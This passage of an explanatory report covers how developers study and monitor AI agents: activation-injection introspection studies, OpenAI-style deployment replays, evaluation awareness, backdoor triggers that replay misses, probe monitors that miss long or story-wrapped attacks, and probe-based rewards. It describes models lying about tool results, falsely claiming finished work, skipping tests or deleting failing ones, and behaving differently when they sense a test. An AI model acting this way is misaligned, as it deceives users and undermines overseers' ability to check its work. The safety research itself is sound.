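*Latent Introspection* (2026) found a similar problem in a smaller Qwen model. Earlier injections hardly affected its answers to questions with an obvious yes or no, but they shifted answers to confusing questions by up to 25.8 percentage points. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept. According to Ferrara, models could not reliably distinguish such a prompt from a change to their activations.

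*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the cause inside Gemma3-27B. Some features in the layers after the injection respond to the disturbance and suppress others that would lead the model to answer "no". The ability to detect injections first appears in the later stage of training that teaches the model to prefer some answers over others. Before that, the model claims injections about equally often whether or not there was one. Removing the direction associated with refusals makes it report far more real injections and a few false ones. The study also found the direction that best separated the concepts the model noticed from those it missed. Swapping only the part of an injected concept along that direction lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, and swapping everything except that part lowered it to 44.4%. Detection therefore depends on more than one direction, and test-skipping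 may too.

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to notice injections, and the best of them became very good at it. Ferrara tested eight models without this training, the largest with about 15 billion weights, and none could tell a real change from a sham.

| Model and study | Detects a real change | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | About 20%, with the concept named | 0 of 100 |
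| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B before later training (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 39.5% to 41.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemma3-27B after later training (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, refusal direction removed (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 63.8% | 7.3% |
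| Best model trained to detect steering (Rivera and Africa) | 95.5% | 0% |
| Eight smaller models (Ferrara) | No better than chance | No better than chance |

The zeros are uncertain, because with no false alarms in 30 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%. The studies also differ in the models they used, what they injected and how they counted a detection, so the rows are not a ranking. Ferrara's models were probably much smaller than Lindsey's, and Ferrara mostly altered activations in ways that did not correspond to any concept.

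In nearly all these trials, the experimenters told the model about injections and asked it about them, which nobody would do with the coding agent's copy. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers seemed to reflect the injected concept. Spontaneous detection therefore looks rare, at least in models of that generation. Newer models may be better at it, and Canale and Soulis were already testing Claude Opus 5.5.

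A copy's activations may reflect a change that the copy doesn't report. In two of Ferrara's models, a probe distinguished altered runs from sham runs by their activations, with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy at the altered layer and no errors at several later layers. One of the two, Qwen2.5-7B, always answered that nothing had changed, but its average stated confidence was 0.62 after a real change and 0.86 after a sham. The information was available to later layers, though they may not have used it for anything important.

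The random change is a partial safeguard. If any disturbance makes the copy behave better, the random group should also run its tests more often. But Lindsey's model detected concepts more readily than random vectors, and Rivera and Africa's trained models detected only vectors similar to those in their training, so a copy could detect the damping of *d* and miss the random change. The analysts can add another control by steering some copies towards an unrelated concept, such as bread, at a strength that disturbs the output equally. If these copies also start running their tests, damping *d* may have worked because the copy detected the interference.

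Researchers can search the copies' reasoning for remarks about being tested or having strange thoughts, and compare how often these occur in each group. If they want to ask a copy directly, they should do so in a separate branch, because the question itself may make it suspicious. A copy that notices the change can't necessarily resist it. Rivera and Africa's trained models were easier to steer than the originals, so a copy might remark that something is wrong with it and still skip its tests less often.

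## How well replay predicts live behaviour

In the invented figures above, damping *d* at half strength cut skipped tests from 60% of replays to 41%. The coding company can't tell from this how often the live agent would skip its tests after the same change. The figures come only from recorded runs with skipped tests, so they don't describe ordinary runs. Users will also send new bug reports, live tools will fail in ways the record doesn't contain, and a copy may behave differently because it recognises a test. Measuring how much this matters requires forecasting live behaviour from replays and then checking the forecasts, as OpenAI did in 2026.

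### Deployment Simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-step method, Deployment Simulation. The researchers randomly sample user messages from recent conversations with the current model and delete everything that came after each one. An unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for previously unseen kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind they want to track and use the share of replies that the grader flags as the forecast. After release, they run the same graders on live conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

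The method tests how well records predict live behaviour. It doesn't involve examining activations or altering a suspected direction in them, and the model that replies is not a copy of the one that had the conversation. Accurate predictions would therefore support using recorded inputs, but they wouldn't show that a finding about internal structure holds in live use.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven categories concern forbidden content, such as harassment. The other nine include inventing tool results and falsely claiming to have finished work. The sample excludes business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Each replay produces only one reply, because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early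 experiments.

### Larger changes and smaller ones

A developer first wants to know whether a problem will get better or worse. OpenAI's existing method was to test new models on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this method with replay on forbidden content over three releases. In 13 cases, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7. In three of the six cases the difficult prompts missed, they gave no direction because no model produced any extremist content on them. Over all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, replay was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

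The forecasts of actual rates were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7. Forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some of the behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and any sensible forecast would reflect differences that large.

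A better comparison for replay is a forecast that each category's rate will stay at last month's live rate. Williams and colleagues scored both forecasts in each category with the average penalty used to train a probe, taking the forecast rate as *p* and the grader's verdict on each live reply as the label. For GPT-5.4, replay had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher overall. Replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the other 9. When a rate changes little, last month's live rate is hard to improve on because it contains no simulation error.

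These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lies about tools tripled, and replay predicted the increase almost exactly, which nobody could have done from the old rate. Replay also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. These two results nearly cancel out in the average penalty, and most of the remainder comes from calculator hacking.

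The timing of the forecasts also matters. The only ones OpenAI registered before the release of GPT-5.4, on 6 March, beat neither baseline by a statistically significant margin. The team then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results. These clearly beat the difficult prompts (*p* = 0.006). The team later corrected a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, which left only a marginal advantage (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this last result should not count as confirmatory.

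### The calculator error

Finding a behaviour in replays seems to be easier than estimating how often it will occur. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. This first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their audit of replays would have revealed it before release. But it also produced their largest forecasting error, for GPT-5.4. They predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

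To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. Apart from chance, any gap between this replay and the live rate must come from the replay environment, such as different software settings or tools that respond differently. Comparing this replay with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, shows the effect of the changed conversations. Suppose the forecast is 10, the replay on the new conversations gives 12 and the live rate is 30. The changed conversations contribute a factor of 1.2 and the environment a factor of 2.5, which together make the live rate 3 times the forecast. If the live rate were 10, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would match the live rate.

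For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. Without the environment's contribution, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that they generated the replays with different software from that used to serve live users, a difference they have since removed. Such a mismatch matters much more than rounding differences between runs, which should mostly average out over so many replies.

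Changes in conversations still affect how well replay predicts live behaviour. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed system prompts during this time. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend replaying the most recent conversations. Shadow running goes further by feeding live inputs to the changed system without using its outputs.

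OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reduces the environment error by comparing replays with other replays. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both answered messages from GPT-5.5 conversations, so an error that affects both models equally cancels out. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more forbidden sexual content and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health than GPT-5.5. Either change could be due to chance, because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold and did not correct for the number of comparisons. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was only a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the replay software. To check its forecasts fairly, a company has to keep the old software running until the check is done.

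The coding company should also compare the undamped copies it already uses as a baseline with the live agent. If the copies skip their tests in 60% of cases and the live agent skips them in 30% of the same situations, something is wrong with the replay, and the analysts need to find the problem before they rely on the 41%.

### Public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time.

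Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. In the six categories most closely connected to agents' work, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is not surprising, since two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% were only a greeting. For a coding agent, the company's own logs are therefore far more useful than a large public collection of chats. When the grader could not see the models' reasoning, as most outsiders cannot, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0.

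### Simulated tools

Rebuilding an agent's files and outside services exactly is often impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model make up the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded Codex runs by OpenAI employees, replacing the original agent, GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5.

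The model that simulated the tools could see the original run, so it could repeat a recorded answer when the agent made the same request. It also had the code as it was during that run, in a container where it could execute commands. For everything else, it could search a database of past tool calls and had read-only access to network services.

Another model then received the start of a run with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

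The tool results could still have been wrong. The simulator and the judge were both GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed the simulator's mistakes about what a test failure looks like. A simulated test suite could print a believable "all tests passed" for code that would really have failed. The agent would then accurately report the result it saw, whereas the live agent would have had to fix the code. Running the real tests in the container avoids this, and the coding company can do that for most of what its agent does. The original run also becomes less helpful once the new agent takes a different path. Rates of misbehaviour are better evidence than the judge's score. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex work with simulated tools, OpenAI found that these rates were "just about, within error bars" of the live rates.

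OpenAI has used such replays in release decisions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the replays contributed to the finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

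### Whether the model can tell

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Arnold and Scheutz wanted to prevent this by hiding their tests. Recorded conversations should also help prevent it, because people wrote them for real reasons.

Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. In a separate call, the model read each finished conversation and classified it as a test or real use. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and another searched for metagaming, any reasoning about how overseers will grade or monitor the model.

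| Measure | Replay | Real traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.12% | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.007% | 0.018% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.076% | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

Replay looks much more like real use than the traditional tests do, since obvious signs such as exam-style questions often revealed that those were tests. Models even show slightly less awareness of being tested in replays than in real traffic. A commenter on the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models become suspicious when tools return errors or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens less in replays without simulated tools.

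Similar rates of detection do not prove similar behaviour. The difference between 5.12% and 5.38% is 260 replies per 100,000, while the live rate of calculator hacking was 35 per 100,000. A model could recognise a few hundred replays, behave perfectly in all of them and hide a rare behaviour completely, and the two percentages would still be almost the same. The two sets of conversations in which the model was suspicious may also have little in common. Even a model that suspects nothing will behave differently if its browser works differently.

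The detection test also relies on the model answering honestly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested this assumption. They also had six models judge whether conversations came from tests, and all six rated those with Claude Opus 4.5's replies as the least test-like. Across all the conversations, which model wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judgements. The effect remained even after the judging model had rewritten the last nine messages. Replay leaves this clue in place, because a new model that continues an old conversation reads text in another model's style. Li and colleagues did not test whether this changes what the new model does.

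Other independent results give some support for using real records. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and had a language model play the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges. A judge compared each result with a different real session and chose the partly simulated one as more realistic 42% of the time. In the same comparison, it chose the untouched originals 43% of the time and scenarios a model had invented from scratch 29% of the time. In 900 such audits, no model said outright that it was being tested, and five seemed unsure. However, the realism comparison used only ten sessions, and the judge read the real beginning along with the simulated end. The realism score depended almost entirely on which session the audit had started from, so the judge may have given the simulated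 part little weight.

Making a test more realistic can also change which misbehaviour it finds. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, took tests that a model had invented and had the tested model criticise each message and suggest how to make it more lifelike. Models rated the original tests as more realistic than real transcripts between 1% and 14% of the time, and the revised tests between 6% and 26% of the time. In the revised tests, GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that was part of routine work. The revised tests were also longer and less blunt, so these changes don't isolate the effect of a model's awareness that it is being tested. But they suggest that an unrealistic test can lead developers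 to worry about the wrong behaviour.

Low rates of misbehaviour may be harder to interpret in newer models. Transformer quotes Apollo, an outside evaluator that tested GPT-6 Astra, as saying that low rates "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, because it was more often aware of being tested. OpenAI later added to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

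### What a clean record allows

Even a perfect replay can miss rare failures. If a failure has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = −log(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A million replays without a failure are therefore consistent with up to 3 failures per million, or about 300 in 100 million live uses. The true number may be zero, but the replays can't prove it.

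For the coding company, the bound is much looser. Its agent does 10,000 runs a month, so after a month without a failure it could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need three million clean runs, which would take 25 years at that pace. Replaying each of the 10,000 runs 300 times would not be a substitute, because the replays would cover only the same 10,000 situations.

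The bound also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Researchers usually want more than one example before they call something a new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find anything that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With 700,000 live conversations, they could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occur more often than about 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations, almost seven times the simple bound. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing at all in a sample of one million.

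### Choosing and weighting the records

Analysts can look for rare failures more efficiently by replaying more of the risky conversations, then correcting for this with importance weighting. If a kind of conversation makes up a share *P* of live use and a share *Q* of the sample, each example of that kind is weighted by *P*/*Q*. Williams and colleagues suggest this method as a future improvement.

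Suppose risky conversations are 1% of live use, and the analysts replay 500,000 of them and 500,000 ordinary ones. They find 100 failures among the risky conversations and none among the others. The estimated failure rate over all live use is 0.01 × 100/500,000, or 2 per million. A random sample of a million would have contained only about two failures, which is too few to learn much from. But ordinary conversations could still add as many as 0.99 × 3/500,000, or about 6 failures per million, to the overall rate. The method works well if the analysts know which conversations are risky, but it gives a weaker bound on failures in the rest.

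The same idea could in principle predict a changed agent's behaviour from the old agent's runs, without running the changed agent at all. Each old run would count more if the new agent would be more likely to produce it, and less if it would be less likely. For a run with actions *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, each taken in context *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the weight is the product over all steps *t* of

P_new(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) / P_old(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ).

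Tool results don't affect how likely a recorded run is under one version of the agent relative to the other, because the same command in the same situation has the same chance of each result, whichever version issued it. The company has the weights of both versions, so it could calculate the probability of the agent's recorded tokens under each.

Small ratios multiply into large weights. If the ratio is 1.1 at every step, the weight after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. An ordinary improvement could cause this. Suppose the old agent follows its instructions 90% of the time at each step, and the new one 99%. The new agent will get through 100 steps without a lapse in 37% of its runs, but the old one in only one run out of 38,000. A record of 10,000 old runs probably contains no such run, so it has no information about what the new agent will do more than a third of the time. If the record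 does contain one, that run will outweigh all the others combined. And if the new agent does something the old one never did, the record will contain no examples of it to weight.

Deployment Simulation mostly avoids this problem by having the new model write only one reply. Over many steps, the new agent's own actions soon lead to situations that aren't in the record. For example, the damped coding agent will run its tests more often, so it will see more failures. It might then fix its code or delete the failing test. Old runs in which the agent skipped its tests don't show which it would do, and neither do replays that stop as soon as the copy requests a test run.

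The analysts can let the copy continue, but they then have to supply what the record lacks. If they reuse the user's recorded messages, these may no longer fit what the copy says. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) describes this problem in replays of 30 conversations between people seeking support and human supporters. A language model took the supporter's place, but the other person's messages were still replies to what the human supporter had said. A model can play the user instead, but *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with 1,000 real conversations and found that the simulated users tend to leave out the friction that real people bring. Tests with simulated users may therefore give overly optimistic results.

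### Triggers that the record does not contain

Replay can miss failures that don't happen at random, such as a backdoor that responds to a specific trigger. If no recorded conversation contains the trigger, replaying the conversations will not set the backdoor off, however many times analysts do it. The 3/*n* bound doesn't help, because it applies only to inputs that arrive about as often as they did in the record, and someone who knows the trigger can send it whenever they like.

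Guessing the trigger is not practical either. There are about 140 trillion strings of ten lowercase letters, and a million random attempts would cover less than one hundred-millionth of them. A trigger could also be a date next year, which no old conversation has as its current date, or a tool the company plans to add next month. Williams and colleagues warn that even with better sampling, old conversations may not bring out failures that depend on a model's new abilities or tools. The coding company can test the future date and the new tool deliberately, but for a secret phrase it would do better to look for signs of a backdoor in the weights.

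## How a finding reaches the running agent

The coding company's analysts now have a plausible finding that damping the direction *d* makes copies of the agent skip their tests less often. Installing the damping is only one way to use this finding. The table lists the options, starting with the one that alters the agent least.

| Way back to the agent | What the analysts tested on the copy | What is new in live use |
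|---|---|---|
| Tell people | Whether the finding holds in recorded runs | People change how they use the agent |
| Add a monitor | How many recorded runs it flags, rightly and wrongly | Unfamiliar inputs, and whatever follows an alarm |
| Steer the activations | Skipped tests, with damping from one point in the run | Damping throughout every run |
| Edit memory or instructions | The next decision after the edit | Weeks of work that build on the edited text |
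| Edit the weights | The target behaviour and some unrelated tasks | Every use of the model |
| Train on the finding | How well a probe scores finished outputs | A model that training pushes towards high scores |

### Telling people

The company can warn its programmers that the agent sometimes reports a fix without running the tests, so that they can run the tests themselves. If the analysts are wrong about the cause, this leads only to a few unnecessary test runs. The warning can still affect the agent indirectly, since programmers who trust the agent less may give it only easy bugs.

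Telling people may also be enough. An engineer who hears about the problem can set up the project so that nobody can merge a fix until the tests pass. That works whether or not *d* is related to the skipping.

### Monitors that meet longer inputs

A monitor doesn't change what the model computes, but it can still fail in live use if the inputs differ from those it was trained on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. All the training prompts were short, but real users sometimes paste in whole code repositories, so the researchers also hid attack requests in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

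A standard linear probe missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. It scores each token and averages the scores:

score = (1/*n*) × (*w* · *h*₁ + *w* · *h*₂ + … + *w* · *h*ₙ).

Suppose the attack request is 100 tokens long and adds 10 to each of those tokens' scores. The prompt's average score then goes up by 5 if the prompt is 200 tokens long, but only by about 0.001 if it is 900,000 tokens long.

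Using the highest-scoring token instead of the average solves this problem, but among a million harmless tokens a few will score high by accident. Kramár and colleagues' probe instead takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. This reduces the influence of a single odd token while still letting a short request stand out.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
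|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learns how much each token counts) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts worked about as well as the redesign but made training 22 times as expensive. The redesigned probe still missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several messages and 42% of those another model had worked into a story. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

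The probe worked best when it classified the clear cases itself and passed the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. The error measure gives false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks.

Google has since put probes of this kind into the version of Gemini that its users talk to. Kramár and colleagues call the deployment successful but give no error rates from live use, so the evidence of how well the probes work still comes from tests before release. Other companies also monitor live use. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI monitors for misalignment whenever outside users run GPT-6 Astra with tools, and says this takes significant computing power.

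The coding company's probe could fail in the same way. If its training examples come mostly from quick fixes, the analysts should test it on the agent's longest runs before they rely on it.

### Knowing when to step in

A common way to respond to an alarm is to predict how likely the agent is to fail and intervene when the probability is high. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can work badly even if the predictions are good.

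The coding agent could have the same 80% chance of falsely reporting a fix in two runs, but a reminder to run the tests might help in only one of them. In the first run, the agent has overlooked the tests, and the reminder would get it to run them. In the second, the test suite is broken, so the reminder would waste forty minutes.

If *s* is the situation so far and *Q* is the expected value of a choice, including its costs, the advantage of intervening is

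*Q*(intervene, *s*) − *Q*(continue, *s*).

A failure score describes only what happens if the agent continues. It therefore gives no direct information about the first term.

A live run can't supply both terms either, because it shows the result of only one choice. Zhang and colleagues got both by replaying games of ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, with two small language models as players. They replayed each game to a chosen point, then let the player continue, handed the game to an expert or quit. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best 46% of the time and quitting 48%.

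They measured regret, which is how far a decision fell short of the best one available, on average. They kept the inputs and the kind of predictor the same and changed only what the predictor learned to estimate. Regret was 0.513 when the predictor estimated whether the player would fail and 0.094 when it estimated how well a handover would turn out.

Better calibration did not help. A score is well calibrated if, for example, players fail in 70% of the situations with a predicted risk of 70%. Zhang and colleagues recalibrated a confidence score so that its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret stayed at 0.318. Recalibration changes the scores' values but not their order, so if situations that need a handover are mixed in with hopeless ones, they stay mixed.

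In a further test with 300 new tasks, the controllers decided after every step whether to hand the game over to GPT-5.4, which would then finish it.

| When to hand over | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| When predicted failure is high | 48% | 37% |
| When a controller trained on replayed outcomes chooses it | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

The improvement may come partly from quitting hopeless games sooner, and this test did not separate that effect from better handovers. A failure also subtracted as much from the score as a success added, so the best controller scored only 0.03 higher than quitting every game at the start. On two sets of reasoning questions, where intervening meant asking the same model to check its answer, the gains were small, and one was indistinguishable from zero.

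This gives the coding company a reason to use the copy for more than training a failure predictor. The analysts can restart it from each point where the monitor raised an alarm, once with a reminder and once without, and record when the reminder helped. In ALFWorld, running both branches took about twice as much compute as running only the continuation.

### Steering the live agent

The analysts tested damping by restarting copies just after the agent's last edit. During a live run, no one can tell which edit will be the last, so the harness would have to damp *d* from the start, including while the model reads the bug report and writes the fix. The analysts have not tested that. They could switch the damping on only when a probe's score is high, but then it would be on or off at the wrong times whenever the probe was wrong. Either way, they should rerun the experiment with the exact version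 they intend to install.

They also need to measure success without using *d*. After damping, the reading along *d* at that layer is

(*h* − *α*(*h* · *d*)*d*) · *d* = (1 − *α*)(*h* · *d*).

At half strength, the reading therefore falls by half immediately, even if the agent skips its tests as often as before. The log of test commands is a better measure.

Steering is easy to stop because it doesn't change the agent's weights. But anything the agent wrote while steering was on remains in its notes and the project.

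### Editing memory, instructions and weights

Deleting the note about the forty-minute test suite looks like a smaller change than altering activations, but its effect may not last, because the agent can write the same note again the next time it has to wait for the tests. The analysts would have to let the copy work through several sessions to see whether the note comes back.

Small edits to text can also do unexpected damage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two changes made in 2026 to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that passed internal tests and then caused problems in live use. Neither change came from studying a copy.

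On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the agent's system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no problem. When the company investigated users' complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

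The other change affected what the agent remembered. The software was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning on every later turn. The agent continued working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Code reviews and several kinds of automated test missed the bug, which appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed. Replays that always start with a fresh session would have missed it too.

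Editing the weights has the broadest effect because the model uses them for everything it does. The company should keep the old weights so that it can undo the edit. It should also refit its probes and check *d* again.

### Training on what a probe reads

A developer can also use a finding to train the model, by rewarding outputs that a probe scores highly. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, tried this to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a small open model from Google.

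One probe finds factual claims in the model's text, and a second estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model writes a response that keeps, retracts or corrects it. Another probe scores the correction or retraction. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for being readable and staying on topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, produced the labels used to train the probes. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on rewards from the probes for the first 300 training steps and estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

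The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model while another copy, the student, is trained. Suppose the student has weights *θ* and writes a text *y* with probability P_*θ*(*y*). The frozen copy processes the text, and the probe turns its activations into a reward *R*(*y*). In its simplest form, training adjusts *θ* in the direction of the average of

*R*(*y*) × ∇ log P_*θ*(*y*).

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of weight change that makes the text more likely. *R*(*y*) enters only as a number, and no gradient flows through the probe, so training never calculates how to change activations to improve the probe's score. Because the copy is frozen, the same text always gets the same score. If the probe read the student instead, the student could get a higher reward for the same false claim by representing it differently internally.

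The student can still learn to write text that the frozen copy and its probes wrongly score as a good correction. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, says the student learns to produce tokens that score well on the probes. The hope is that giving correct answers is the easiest way to do this. Prasad and colleagues conclude that this was true in their case, but say it could change with more training.

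They report a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but the trained weights account for only a small part of it:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the text prevent later errors | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions fix individual claims | 12.5 |

The full figure requires the probes to run while the model writes and the software to choose among 32 possible responses to each flagged claim. A company that installed only the trained weights would get the 10 points. Without this training, the original model achieved a reduction of about 31% when it had the probes and inserted its own corrections.

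These are the developer's own results. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the final outputs, so a systematic mistake in its fact-checking could have shaped the rewards and made the results look better. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand. They also found that the trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it was not just avoiding facts. Most standard test scores barely changed, although one fell by two points. The reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations, which is some evidence that it had not learned to represent things differently.

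A small robotics study, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, shows how this approach can go wrong. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a model that controls a simulated robot, and some of these features seemed to go with success. Software then chose the sequence of movements with the highest feature score from several candidates. The chosen sequences scored well above randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as with random choices. It had succeeded in all four when the model ran without either kind of selection.

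Four episodes are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the study involved no training, so it doesn't test Goodfire's method directly. It does show that a score can rise without any benefit. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) reports a better result with other robot-control models. Its probes were trained to predict actual outcomes, and choosing movements by the probes' scores raised success at pushing a plate from 26.7% to 44.3%, though not every task improved. That training may explain the difference, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

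The coding company can check the log to see whether the tests ran and reward that, so it has no good reason to reward low readings along *d*. For misbehaviour that a log search can't find, a probe might be the only practical source of reward. The company should then keep some other check out of training, so it can tell whether the behaviour improved along with the probe score.

### A controlled release

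Suppose the company chooses half-strength damping because it is quick to switch off. The live agent skips its tests in 10% of runs and solves 80% of its bugs. Before the release, the analysts write down criteria for success, such as the skip rate falling by at least three percentage points and the share of bugs solved falling by no more than two. They also list events that would stop the release immediately, such as the agent deleting a failing test. If they chose the criteria afterwards, they could probably find some measure that had improved.

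They then compare the fingerprints of the weights, system prompt, harness and memory with those of the version they tested. Anthropic's bug with the deleted reasoning shows why this matters. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic has since said more of its staff will use the exact build the public uses.

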